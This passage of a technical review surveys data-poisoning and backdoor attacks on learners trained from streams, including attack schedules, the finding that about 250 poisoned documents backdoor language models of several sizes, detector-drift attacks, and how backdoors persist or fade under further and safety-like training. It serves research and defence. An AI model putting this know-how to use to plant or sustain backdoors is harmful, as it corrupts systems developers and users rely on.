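In the two-feature advert model, honest adverts have $t = 0$ for the trigger, so the second term of the matrix does not change the trigger's weight and only the regulariser shrinks it. The middle column therefore applies to backdoors. Every later honest item works against an item meant to reduce the classifier's ordinary accuracy, but provides no evidence against a trigger. In a deep network, honest items can also alter the trigger's effect because they share internal features with it, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

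### The final model or every model along the way

Let $f(\theta)$ measure how well a model suits the attacker, for instance by its error rate. Wang and Chaudhuri distinguish two goals. In the *semi-online* case, only the model at the end of the stream matters, and the attacker maximises $f(\theta_T)$. An advert platform that trains item by item all month but releases one new version at the end would be an example. In the *fully-online* case, every version goes into use as soon as it exists, so the attacker maximises the sum

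$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(\theta_t)$$

An item near the end of the stream can affect only the few models that come after it. An attacker with the fully-online goal therefore has a reason to start early, even if an early item's effect has mostly faded by the final model.

The attacker may alter up to $K$ of the $T$ items. Trying every choice of positions is impossible, since there are about $10^{55}$ ways to choose 40 items out of 400. Wang and Chaudhuri therefore use the product formula to calculate how much a small change to each item would help, and they compare three ways of searching:

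- The *Incremental* attack repeatedly finds the item where a change would help most, alters it a little and recalculates, until it has altered $K$ different items.
- The *Interval* attack considers only runs of $K$ consecutive items. It optimises each run and keeps the best one.
- The *Teach-and-Reinforce* attack alters a block of items at the start and spaces the rest evenly through the stream. With $K = 40$ and half of the changes reserved for the start, it alters the first 20 items and then every 19th.

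Two details of the calculation affect what the results mean for an outsider. The error rate changes in jumps, which makes it unsuitable for gradient calculations, so the attacker instead optimizes the model's fit to a set of test items with inverted labels. He also changes only the features of the items he alters, not their labels. This is not clean-label poisoning, despite the fixed labels, because reversing all of an item's features has the same effect on this learner as reversing its label. An annotator who saw the altered item might well label it differently.

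Wang and Chaudhuri tested the attacks on streams of 400 items from four datasets: artificial points in two clusters, handwritten ones and sevens, pictures of sandals and boots, and spam. Each classifier had already been trained on separate data and reached more than 90% accuracy on a clean stream. They also tested an attacker who ignored the order of the stream and one who only flipped labels. The best online attack did better than both.

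With the semi-online goal, the Incremental and Interval attacks mostly altered items near the end of the stream when the rate was constant or decayed slowly, but altered items at the start when it decayed quickly. This agrees with the right-hand column of the table, and Wang and Chaudhuri likewise attribute the fast-decay result to the final model's dependence on a few early items. With the fully-online goal, the changes moved towards the start under every schedule, although the Incremental attack spread them more widely on the two image datasets when the rate was constant or decayed slowly. Teach-and-Reinforce generally worked best for the fully-online goal, and the other two attacks worked better for the semi-online goal.

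The attacks were most damaging under fast decay. Wang and Chaudhuri suggest averaging the model over many steps so that a few items don't dominate it, but they did not test this.

The positions the Interval attack chose are informative about the learner, but the attack is far beyond what an ordinary advertiser could do. When recording these positions, Wang and Chaudhuri let the attack alter 40 of the 400 items in the image datasets, 80 in the spam data and 160 in the artificial data, which is 10% to 40% of the stream.

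### Steering a model without seeing the future

Zhang and colleagues study an attacker who can't see future items in the stream. They treat the attack as a control problem, like keeping a vehicle on course in unpredictable wind.

The *state* is the pair $(\theta_t, z_t)$, the current model and the arriving item. The attacker's *action* is the item $a_t$ that he passes on in its place. The victim then updates on $a_t$, and the environment produces the next item at random. Each step has a *running cost*:

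$$g_t = \kappa \cdot \text{miss}(\theta_t) + \text{change}(z_t, a_t)$$

The first part measures how far the model is from what the attacker wants, the second measures how much he has altered the item, and $\kappa$ sets the balance between them. He tries to minimise the total $\sum_t \gamma^t g_t$, where the discount $\gamma$ makes later costs count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a cost 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

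An attacker can measure how far the model is from the goal by its distance to a chosen model or, for a backdoor, by its loss on special examples that the attacker wants it to misjudge. Zhang and colleagues define the backdoor measure but test only the distance measure.

To minimise the total exactly, the attacker would need to know the probability distribution of future items. He can approximate it with *model predictive control*, a method that engineers use in cars and refineries. At each step he does the following:

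1. He adds the latest item to his record of what has arrived so far.
2. He draws a plausible future from that record, say the next 100 items.
3. He searches for the sequence of 100 altered items that would give the lowest total cost in that future.
4. He carries out only the first alteration.
5. When the next real item arrives, he discards the rest of the plan and makes a new one from the model's current state.

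Replanning stops errors in the predicted future from accumulating. Zhang and colleagues' other method trains a neural network before the attack, by trial and error on simulated streams, to choose an action for any state. It needs more preparation but no planning during the attack.

### Why expensive early steps pay

In Zhang and colleagues' synthetic test, the victim is a clustering program, which learns the centres of two groups of numbers. The true centres are −1 and 1, the program starts at −2 and 2, and the attacker wants to drive it outwards to −3 and 3. After 500 items, the cumulative costs were:

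| Attacker | Cost |
|---|---|
| No attack | 3643 |
| Greedy | 3372 |
| Planning | 1265 |
| Learned policy | 1267 |
| Full foresight | 1256 |

The greedy attacker minimises only the current step's running cost, so he alters each item slightly and achieves almost nothing. The planning attacker starts with large changes, which have a higher running cost than doing nothing, and pushes the centres quickly towards their targets. Smaller changes are then enough to hold them there.

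A rough calculation shows why the attackers behave so differently. Suppose a single centre is at 2, its target is 3, and the penalty for missing is 10 times the squared distance, as in the test. Moving an item outwards by $\Delta$ adds a penalty of $\Delta^2$. At a learning rate of 0.01, it also brings the centre $0.01\Delta$ closer to the target, which reduces the penalty for missing by about $0.2\Delta$ at the next step. The greedy attacker weighs $0.2\Delta$ against $\Delta^2$ and chooses $\Delta = 0.1$, which moves the centre by 0.001. But the centre keeps 99% of that shift at each later step. With a discount of 0.99, the reductions over the whole future add up to about $10\Delta$, and the best choice is $\Delta = 5$. A real plan would use smaller changes, because each later step also closes some of the gap, but they would still be much larger than the greedy ones.

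The planning attacker's cost was within 1% of the cost with full foresight. In this test the items came independently from one simple distribution, so knowing what kind of items to expect was nearly as good as knowing the items themselves.

Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern on ten real-data tasks with streams of 300 items. Planning matched full foresight on the seven tasks where it looked 80 steps ahead. On the other three, limited computing time allowed only 20 steps, and the learned policy did better than planning. In several tasks, the total cost was higher than with no attack for about the first 50 items and then fell rapidly.

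Greedy attacks can do better than these results suggest. In *Attacks on Online Learners*, Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023) also let the attacker look only one step ahead, but they multiply the benefit at that step by a factor that he tunes on past data. In their linear model, the right factor is about the number of steps that a change to the model lasts. That was 50 in their experiments, and the savings in the clustering example also came to about 50 times those of a single step. The corrected greedy attack did almost as well as one with full foresight while using a small fraction of the computation, so an attacker who knows how long his changes will last apparently doesn't need an elaborate plan.

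Margiotta and colleagues' attacker changes labels instead of inputs, and he tries to teach the model the exact opposite of the right answers. In the long run, a linear model under attack settles at

$$\theta = (1-2d)\,\theta_{\text{honest}}$$

where $d$ is 0 without an attack and 1 if the attacker gets everything he wants. As long as $d$ is below one half, the weights shrink but keep their signs, and every classification stays correct. Past one half, all of them flip. An operator who watches only the accuracy could therefore see nothing wrong until it collapses. With real images and larger networks, Margiotta and colleagues also found a sharp drop beyond a critical attack strength. The collapse comes from trying to reverse every answer, so it doesn't carry over to a backdoor, which leaves ordinary accuracy alone throughout.

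### What the theoretical guarantee covers

Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the attacker loses by estimating the distribution of items instead of knowing it. Let $C$ be the largest possible running cost of one step. Let $\varepsilon$ be the total difference between the estimated and the true probabilities, added up over all possible items, so that it lies between 0 and 2. The attacker's extra cost is then at most

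$$\frac{\gamma\, C\, \varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

This looks reassuring for the attacker, since the loss shrinks in proportion to his error. But no attacker can ever pay more than $C/(1-\gamma)$ in total, because that is the discounted sum of the maximum cost at every step. The bound therefore says something only if it is smaller than that:

$$\frac{\gamma\, C\, \varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2} < \frac{C}{1-\gamma} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \varepsilon < \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}$$

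At $\gamma = 0.99$, the value used in all the experiments, $\varepsilon$ has to be below about 0.01. If a stream can contain only 100 different items, Zhang and colleagues' formula for estimation error requires about 1.4 million observations to guarantee this with 95% confidence. Their attackers had at most about 1,300. The bound is a worst case, and the attacks worked well without that guarantee, so the argument for planning under uncertainty depends on the experiments.

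### Attackers who control items by chance

An advertiser can't replace other people's uploads, and on a busy platform he has little control over where his own appear in the stream. A line of theory that Goldblum and colleagues trace to 1985 models a similar situation. In a *p-tampering* attack, the attacker controls each arriving item with probability $p$, independently of the others. In *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2017), he must supply correctly labelled items and can't see future ones. He also doesn't need to see the items he replaces, so he is similar to a user whose uploads make up a random share $p$ of the stream.

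The attacker wants the finished model to misclassify one chosen test item. Whenever he gets a turn, he estimates how likely that mistake is, given the stream so far, and supplies a correctly labelled item that makes it more likely. In the simplest version, he draws one fresh honest example and decides whether to use it. He doesn't need to fabricate anything, and nobody could show from a single item that he had done anything wrong.

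Mahloujifar and colleagues prove that a more general version of the attack works to some extent against every learner that isn't already certain to get the item right. If $\mu$ is the probability of the mistake without an attack and $\nu$ is the variance of the error across random training sets, the attack raises the probability by at least

$$\frac{p\,\nu}{1 + p\mu - p}$$

apart from an error that more computation can make as small as the attacker likes. For a classifier whose training involves no randomness, $\nu = \mu(1-\mu)$, and the new probability simplifies to $\mu/(1-p+p\mu)$. Suppose the model would get the chosen item wrong 10% of the time. An attacker with half of the stream can raise this to at least 18%, one with a tenth to 11%, and one with a hundredth to just 10.1%. These are guaranteed minimums, and attacks tailored to a particular learner can do far better, as the clean-label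 experiments showed. But for an advertiser with a small share of the uploads, the guarantee amounts to almost nothing.

The same paper shows that if some rule fits all the data perfectly, a learner can still find a good rule despite such an attacker, for any $p$ below 1. A share $1-p$ of the stream is still an untampered random sample, and the attacker's items never contradict it because they are correctly labelled. An attacker who can also use wrong labels can make the data worthless by controlling half of the items.

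If the attacker can instead choose which items to replace after seeing them, learning can become impossible, even if his total is still limited to a share $p$. This is because he can remove the honest examples that matter most, which an attacker who only adds items cannot do.

Neither result rules out a backdoor. The guarantee that learning succeeds covers only inputs like those in the honest data, and an input with a trigger isn't one of them.

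Unlike an ordinary user, this attacker sees every earlier item in the stream and can simulate the learner. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (2020) suggests that seeing the data helps an attacker considerably. In its experiment on a linear classifier, an attacker who saw the training data could raise the error in proportion to the share he controlled, while three strategies that ignored the data had no consistent effect. The experiment used data constructed to show such a gap, so it establishes that the gap can exist but not that it is typical.

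Margiotta and colleagues calculate that, when batches are large, limiting the attacker to a share $\rho$ of each batch has the same effect as multiplying the penalty on his changes by $1/\rho$. If he controls a tenth of the items, he needs ten times the attack strength to reach the point of collapse. In their linear model he can compensate by exaggerating numerical labels, but an advertiser can't do that when annotators choose the labels from a fixed list.

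A different approach is to ask how much damage even the best-informed attacker could do. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, assume that he controls each arriving item with a fixed probability and watches the model at every step. They give any model $\theta$ an arbitrary score $h(\theta)$. Over a long run the rises and falls in the score cancel out, so the average damage equals the average of

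$$\text{damage}(\theta) + \mathbb{E}\,[h(\theta')] - h(\theta)$$

where $\theta'$ is the model after the next update. This average can't exceed the largest value that the expression takes for any model and any permitted poisoned item. A well-chosen score makes that largest value small.

The bound also holds for an attacker who can only submit data, as long as his share of the stream stays within the assumed probability, because he knows less and can do less. Bose and colleagues calculated the bound for simple classifiers of digits, clothing and photographs with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned, and for a linear model that predicts how helpful people will find a chatbot's answers. None of the attacks they tried on the image classifiers exceeded it. The learning rate and the regulariser strongly affected the bound, as expected from the influence formula. So far they can calculate it only for averages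 and linear models, and their image tests measure damage to ordinary accuracy.

### Attackers who see only their own answers

The most realistic evidence on streams comes from *test-time adaptation*, in which a deployed model adjusts itself to the inputs it is asked to classify. Nobody labels these inputs, so the model learns from its own predictions or from the inputs' general statistics. Anyone who can query the model can therefore influence its training slightly.

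*Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023) describes an attacker who uploads inputs through the same interface as other users, without knowing the model's architecture, parameters or training data. The attacker sends poisoned inputs prepared in advance to make the model less accurate for those users. In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024), Su, Li and colleagues object that this attack injects all its poison before adaptation begins. They also criticise a second attack that uses the model's current parameters and other users' inputs.

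Su and colleagues assume a more restricted attacker, who supplies only part of the stream while other people are using the service and sees the model's confidences only for his own inputs. He can't test an idea by repeating a query, because each query changes the model. He knows the architecture and the initial parameters, which is plausible if the operator started from a model that anyone can download.

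To track the changing model, the attacker keeps a copy of the initial version. Each time he submits inputs, he adjusts the copy until its outputs resemble the real model's, then uses it to design his next inputs. Su and colleagues found that this worked about as well as using the real parameters. Zhi and colleagues, however, found their stand-in models useless for predicting which images the victim model would be uncertain about. The results probably differ because those stand-ins started from different parameters, whereas this copy starts from the victim's own and is corrected throughout.

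The attacker also can't measure his effect on other people's inputs. Su and colleagues therefore keep the internal features of his poisoned inputs close to those of ordinary ones, so that damage on his own inputs is likely to carry over to the rest. Their attack was more effective than earlier ones under the same rules, but they conclude that test-time adaptation is more robust than researchers had believed, since much of the apparent danger had come from giving the attacker too much access.

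*FedPoisonTTP* (2025) reports a similar comparison for models that several users adapt jointly. An attacker with a stand-in model still did harm, though less than one with the real parameters. Merging the users' models more often strengthened both attacks.

Research on *continual learning*, where a network learns one task after another, has moved in the same direction more slowly. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) notes that the most common attacks rely on access to the trained model, and presents one that doesn't. But its attacker has access to a whole task's data, much more than an ordinary uploader has. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) separates attacks that recur throughout training from those that hit only a fixed number of tasks, but assumes that the attacker knows the current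 model and dataset.

An advertiser can still use some of this. He chooses when to upload, and he may notice from changed answers that a new version has appeared. He normally can't find out the learning-rate schedule, which determines whether early or late items count for more. If the rate decays fast and he guesses wrong, his adverts could have a small fraction of the influence they would have had at the start. Spreading them evenly avoids the worst case. Wang and Chaudhuri's search also chose this version of Teach-and-Reinforce most often against the final model under constant and slowly decaying rates. If the operator instead retrains on shuffled monthly batches, the advertiser only has to decide which months to submit in.

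## How much poison is needed and how long it lasts

An advertiser who has chosen when to submit still has to decide how many adverts to send, and needs to know how long a backdoor will last as the platform continues training on other people's data.

### Shares and numbers

Researchers usually report the amount of poison as a share of the training data. For a commercial malware detector, the 1% that Severi and colleagues used would mean at least 100,000 files. Supplying a fixed share looks even less practical for language models. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Yiming Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the training text. A common rule of thumb is to train a model on 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) for every parameter. A model with 13 billion parameters would then train on 260 billion tokens, and the attacker would have to supply 260 million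 of them.

The two-feature advert model suggests that the poisoned share of the training set may not be what matters. Honest adverts don't change the trigger's weight, so without a regulariser the attacker needs about 470 updates on an uncertain advert to raise that weight to 3.6, whether the training set contains ten thousand honest adverts or ten million. This may not hold for a deep network.

### 250 documents

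Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained 72 models from scratch and poisoned the pretraining data. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, when a model learns to predict the next token of text taken mostly from the public web.

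The researchers planted a harmless backdoor, meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document consisted of the opening of an ordinary text, the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. They chose gibberish because they could measure it at any point in pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests doesn't show up during pretraining, because a model without safety training continues harmful text anyway.

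The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters and were trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much text and on twice as much, and ran every combination three times.

Each model continued the same prompts with and without the trigger. The attack counted as a success if the trigger raised the perplexity of the continuations, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable, by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500 the increase was above 200 at every model size by the end of training.

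The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the two ways of counting compare as follows:

| Parameters | Training text, in tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a share of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

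The backdoor also became effective at about the same stage of every run, after the model had trained on a similar number of poisoned documents. By then, the larger models had trained on far more clean text.

Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution of the poison. This can be at most part of the explanation, because varying the amount of clean text fourfold made little difference to models of the same size.

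The researchers found the same pattern with a different behaviour, switching from English to German, when they resumed the training of an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters. Whether the poison made up 0.1% or 5% of the data, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They found it again in fine-tuning, the shorter stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Using OpenAI's public service, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. In each case, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make it switch to German more than 80% of the time. They fitted a formula to these results:

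$$\text{success rate} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{k}}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of examples and $k$ is the number of poisoned ones. Under this formula, if $n$ rises from 1,000 to 100,000, an attacker needs only about five more poisoned examples to reach the same success rate. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same data.

### From 250 documents to an advert screen

The figure of 250 comes from tests of one behaviour and one way of training. When Souly and colleagues cut the learning rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo to a sixteenth, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. They tested only simple behaviours and left open whether more complex ones, such as an agent taking malicious actions in a particular situation, need more poison.

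Their attacker also has an advantage over an advertiser because nobody labels pretraining documents, so he writes both the trigger and the gibberish that the model should learn to produce after it. This resembles dirty-label poisoning, which needed far fewer images than clean-label poisoning in Turner and colleagues' experiments. The clean-label attacks described earlier used between a few and several hundred images. The language-model results make it plausible that such numbers stay roughly constant as the honest data grow, but the experiments didn't test this.

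Even if an attack needs a constant number of poisoned examples, only those that reach training count. Suppose a platform labels one upload in 100, chosen at random. An attacker who needs 250 labelled adverts then has to upload about 25,000. If uploads grow tenfold but the labelling budget stays the same, the platform labels one in 1,000 and he has to upload about 250,000. So with random selection and a fixed budget, the attacker needs a fixed share of the uploads. He can reduce that share only by making his adverts more likely to be selected, as in Double-Cross.

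### Moving an average step by step

Honest data give much better protection to a model that judges every item by its distance from an average, because every honest item pulls on that average. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, study a detector of this kind. It might protect a web server by comparing each request $x$ with the centre $c$ of past requests, and it raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a fixed radius $r$:

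$$\|x - c\| > r$$

Normal traffic changes, so the detector keeps updating its centre with the requests it accepts. To get a malicious request past it, an attacker can start with requests just inside the boundary, on the side nearest the malicious one. The detector accepts each request and moves its centre slightly towards it, so the attacker can place the next one a little further out. Security researchers sometimes call this "frog-boiling".

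Kloft and Laskov let the attacker "append" data but not "write" it, much like a submit-only attacker. However, they assume that he knows the detector's exact state at every moment, which they argue he can approximate by watching the same traffic.

How many requests he needs depends on what the detector remembers. If it averages everything it has ever accepted, starting with $n$ requests, each new one counts for less than the one before. The attacker's best choice is always a request exactly one radius from the current centre. After $i$ of them, the centre has moved by this many radii:

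$$D = \sum_{k=1}^{i} \frac{1}{n+k} \le \ln\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right)$$

Solving for $i$ shows that he needs at least $n(e^D - 1)$ requests, so the number grows exponentially with the distance. Kloft and Laskov credit this result to Nelson and Joseph (2006) and give their own proof.

If the detector gives every new request the same weight, $1/n$, each of the attacker's requests moves the centre by $1/n$ of a radius and he needs only $nD$ of them. This is the running average from the discussion of streams, with a constant learning rate of $1/n$. For $n = 1{,}000$, the two rules compare as follows:

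| Distance moved | Full memory | Constant weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 1,700 requests | 1,000 requests |
| 2 radii | 6,400 | 2,000 |
| 3 radii | 19,000 | 3,000 |
| 5 radii | 147,000 | 5,000 |

Once the centre has moved three radii, the detector accepts a request that was originally four radii from the centre. With full memory, this shift takes much more poison, but the detector is also slow to follow legitimate changes in traffic, which is what the updates were for. Kloft and Laskov found that other ways of forgetting didn't help. If the detector keeps a fixed number of requests and each new one replaces a random old one, the attacker's progress is the same on average. If each new request replaces the most similar old one, the attacker's progress is still linear, and faster when the requests have many independent features.

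These figures assume that the attacker sends every request the detector sees. Suppose instead that he sends a share $\nu$ and that honest requests centre on the original position. With constant weights, the average change in $D$ at each step is

$$\frac{1}{n}\big(\nu - (1-\nu)\,D\big)$$

The honest requests pull harder the further the centre has moved, and progress stops at

$$D = \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

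An attacker who controls a tenth of the traffic can move the centre by at most 0.11 radii on average, however long the attack continues. Moving it three radii would take three quarters of the traffic. This limit holds only as long as the detector keeps accepting legitimate requests. If the centre has moved so far that many legitimate requests raise alarms, those requests no longer pull it back, and the attacker can move it further. Kloft and Laskov show that the limit still roughly applies if the operator stops the updates as soon as false alarms become too common.

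The attacker may need to move the detector's boundary only slightly. In tests on recorded web traffic, Kloft and Laskov found that 20 known kinds of attack lay between 0.06 and 0.18 radii outside the boundary. Their formula predicted that an attacker would have to supply at least 5.5% of the traffic to cover the shortest of these distances and 15.2% to cover the longest. When they simulated an attack with a predicted minimum of 15.2%, it failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%. They expect that supplying so much traffic to a busy site would be too expensive for most criminals.

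Unlike a backdoor with a trigger, this attack changes what the detector accepts from everybody.

### Templates that update themselves

Some biometric systems also move a reference point with each item they accept. A face-recognition lock, for example, can adjust its stored template of the owner's face after every successful scan, so that it keeps working as the owner ages or grows a beard. *Biometric Backdoors* (2019) describes an attacker who uses these adjustments to bring the template closer to his own features until the system accepts him too. The "backdoor" here is his lasting access, which requires no trigger pattern.

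The attack was designed for attackers who have limited knowledge and can inject only a few samples, and it also worked on black-box models. Against some classifiers, a single poisoned sample succeeded over 40% of the time, probably because a template summarises far fewer samples than the detector's 1,000 requests, so each sample can shift the template much further.

The same step-by-step movement can reveal the attacker, because his samples all push the template in a similar direction. The paper also proposes a check for this, which caught more than 99% of attacks after two injected samples. After only one, it missed about 7% of attacks and rejected about 7% of honest updates.

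### A quiet phase before a collapse

Spreading poison over many updates can also hide an attack on a model's accuracy. An operator who sees accuracy fall a little with every update will probably stop the training. The attacker in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) therefore first alters many batches in a way that barely affects accuracy but makes the model fragile, then ruins it with a single further batch.

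To see how this is possible, let $V$ be a set of test examples and $B$ the next training batch. One update on $B$ changes the loss on $V$ by approximately

$$-\eta\;\nabla_\theta L(V) \cdot \nabla_\theta L(B)$$

Normally the two gradients point in similar directions, so the product is positive and the update lowers the loss on both sets. During the quiet phase, the attacker steers the parameters to values where the gradients point in opposite directions. Then an update that fits the model to $B$ makes it worse on everything else, even if $B$ is an ordinary, unaltered batch.

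In the paper's best-known result, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 82.09% to 27.66% in one update, after 1,000 quiet ones. This was in simulated federated learning, where the attacker tampers with the participants' updates. The effect was much smaller when the attacker could alter only images. In one such test, accuracy fell from about 81% to 70% in the final update, whereas the same kind of poisoned batch without a quiet phase lowered it by only about 3 points. In another, the attacker altered only a tenth of each batch, and accuracy fell from 81% to 75%.

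Pang and colleagues call the last batch a "trigger batch", but it is a batch of training data, unrelated to a backdoor trigger. Their attacker has far more access than an advertiser. He sees the model's state at every step and changes other people's items in the stream. *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023) identifies this interaction with the training process as the main difference from ordinary attacks on accuracy. An advertiser might be able to imitate the gradual schedule, but without the gradients that Pang's attacker uses to decide how to alter each batch.

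### Fading under clean training

Backdoors in real networks usually fade faster than in the two-feature model, because training on anything changes parameters that the backdoor depends on.

Souly and colleagues continued to train their 6.9-billion-parameter model on clean text for at least 1,700 updates after it had learned to switch to German. The success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the batches, although every mixture had given almost perfect success at first. With only three mixtures to compare, they draw no conclusion about which lasts longest. In another test, they used about 5,000 poisoned texts, many more than 250. They gave the model these texts in five batches of nothing but poison shortly before the end of its pretraining, followed by 995 clean batches. The success rate declined quickly at first and then more and more slowly, so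 some of the backdoor was left at the end.

Clean training can also make a backdoor harder to find before removing it. Right after the poisoning, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes made the model switch to German. These accidental activations soon disappeared during clean training, while the real trigger still worked much of the time.

When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on all of the poisoned examples first and then on 100,000 clean ones, the attack's success rate fell close to zero. The attack worked best when the poison was spread evenly through the data. Putting it all at the end also worked if there were at least 100 poisoned examples and the learning rate stayed constant. If the learning rate fell steadily towards zero, late poison had little effect, as the influence formula for streams would suggest.

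Packing many poisoned examples into one batch made each less effective. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the behaviour. This would fit the Double-Cross result that the same number of images worked better spread over two rounds than in one.

Training that directly opposes the planted behaviour removes it much faster than training on unrelated clean data. Souly and colleagues took the version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that switched to German and trained it to answer German questions in English. Just 100 of these examples, none containing the trigger, brought the backdoor's success rate below 30%. The same training reduced it to nearly zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. This was a stand-in for safety training, and the researchers say they have not shown whether pretraining backdoors survive actual safety training.

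Earlier evidence on that question is mixed. They summarise Yiming Zhang and colleagues as finding that backdoors that made a model produce gibberish survived further training, but that backdoors that made it comply with harmful requests mostly didn't. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) found that backdoors survived safety training more often in larger models, but those backdoors were planted after pretraining.

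### Backdoors built to survive

Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, studied forgetting in image classifiers that learn one task after another. They divided CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each, planted a backdoor during the first and trained the model on the other four, using methods meant to preserve what a model has already learned.

Three existing attacks weakened as the model learned more tasks. With Learning without Forgetting, their success rates averaged 73% to 75% over all five tasks, including the early ones, when the attacks still worked well. The researchers also mapped which part of one dog picture the model relied on. At first it relied on the trigger, but later it relied on the dog's face and the attack failed.

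Narcissus, the attack by Zeng and colleagues, was the only clean-label attack of the three, meaning that it doesn't change any labels. It had the lowest average, by a small margin, and in the dog example it was the first to fail, at the second task. This suggests that an attacker who can only submit data may find it harder to make a backdoor last. However, each new task here brings new classes, while an advert classifier keeps using the same labels, which may disturb the backdoor less.

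To make a backdoor last, Guo and colleagues looked for parts of the network that later training leaves alone. They picked 200 neurons that were important for the first task and 200 at random. Over the following tasks, the important ones changed by 0.05 on average and the random ones by 0.36. A backdoor stored in the important neurons should therefore survive longer, and the researchers built two attacks to achieve this kind of persistence:

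- The "latent" attack stores the backdoor in the important neurons while the attacker controls the training of a single task. All later training is honest.
- The "blind" attack changes the program code that calculates the loss, so that every task's training preserves the backdoor. The attacker never sees the training data.

They averaged 90% and 92% respectively in the comparison with the older attacks. The latent attack also worked on a text classifier that learned ten tasks in sequence. Its success rate averaged 93.4% and was 85% on the last task.

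An advertiser couldn't carry out either attack, because he can't edit the training code or run part of the training himself. Both attacks also relabel the poisoned examples. The results show that ordinary updates don't necessarily remove a backdoor, but an outsider would have to place it in the stable neurons through data alone, and Guo and colleagues didn't test whether that's possible.

An attacker can also exploit forgetting directly. Liu and Ditzler (2023), in *PACOL*, describe clean-label poisoning that makes a model forget an earlier task. Suppose the advert classifier learned in March to block a new kind of scam. In June, the attacker alters unrelated adverts slightly, without changing what their correct labels are, so that training on them has nearly the same effect as training on the scam adverts with the wrong label. He looks for altered adverts $x'$ that minimise the distance between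 two gradients:

$$\min_{x'}\; \text{dist}\Big(\nabla_\theta L(x',\, y_{\text{correct}}),\; \nabla_\theta L(x_{\text{scam}},\, y_{\text{wrong}})\Big)$$

If the gradients match, each update on a harmless advert also undoes some of what the classifier learned in March. This attack uses no trigger, so anybody's scam adverts could get through afterwards. The attacker needs the model's parameters, or a good copy of them, to calculate the gradients.

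### Loops that keep their data and loops that discard it

How long a backdoor lasts in a retraining loop depends largely on what the operator does with old data. Some operators store every labelled item and train each new model from scratch on the whole collection, so each version learns the trigger again from the same examples. If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, the honest adverts added between retraining runs give little protection, and the attacker can submit once and stop.

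Stored data also make the damage easier to repair. An operator who identifies the poisoned adverts can delete them and train the next version from scratch on the rest, and that version won't have the backdoor.

If the operator instead continues training from the current model and discards each month's items, the backdoor fades unless the attacker keeps submitting poisoned items. But there may be no data left to inspect when someone discovers it. Deleting stored items wouldn't change the model, so the operator has to go back to an earlier version or train the behaviour away.

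The two-feature model can show what keeping a backdoor alive involves. Suppose each round of honest training leaves 90% of the trigger's weight, and the attacker's new adverts add 0.5 per round:

$$w_t \leftarrow 0.9\,w_t + 0.5$$

The weight rises towards 5 and passes the necessary 3.6 after 13 rounds. If he stops once it is close to 5, the backdoor works for three more rounds and then fails. If honest training left only 80% each time, the weight would never exceed 2.5, and he would have to submit more adverts or strengthen the trigger when he uses it. (These rates are made up, and the success rates in Souly and colleagues' experiments didn't decline by a constant share.)

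Active learning makes it harder to top up the poison, because the loop tends to select fewer triggered adverts once the model starts to learn the trigger. It would select more of them again only after the backdoor had faded.

Many real loops fall between these two extremes. An operator might train on the last twelve months of data, so poison from January has its full effect until the following January, when it drops out of the training set. Other operators keep a small sample of old items and mix it into each update to prevent forgetting. If that sample includes poisoned adverts, the updates will keep reinforcing the backdoor.

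For a detector based on an average, a long memory slows both the attack and the recovery from it. In the example where the centre has moved three radii, if the operator doesn't reset the detector but feeds it requests known to be legitimate, about 700 of them undo half of the shift with constant weights. With full memory, about 20,000 are needed, because the average still includes the attacker's 19,000 requests.

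## User conversations, ratings and agent records as training data for language models

Chatbot users may have more influence over training labels than advertisers, who have no say in how annotators label their adverts. Users can rate the chatbot's answers, and the developer can train the next version on those ratings.

### Four kinds of training data from users

The simplest way to use a conversation is as text to imitate. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training lowers

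$$L = -\ln P(\text{next token} \mid \text{text so far})$$

for the token that actually came next. This is the classifier's loss with tokens as the labels. If the developer trains only on the chatbot's side of the conversation, a user can influence the examples through his prompts but doesn't write them.

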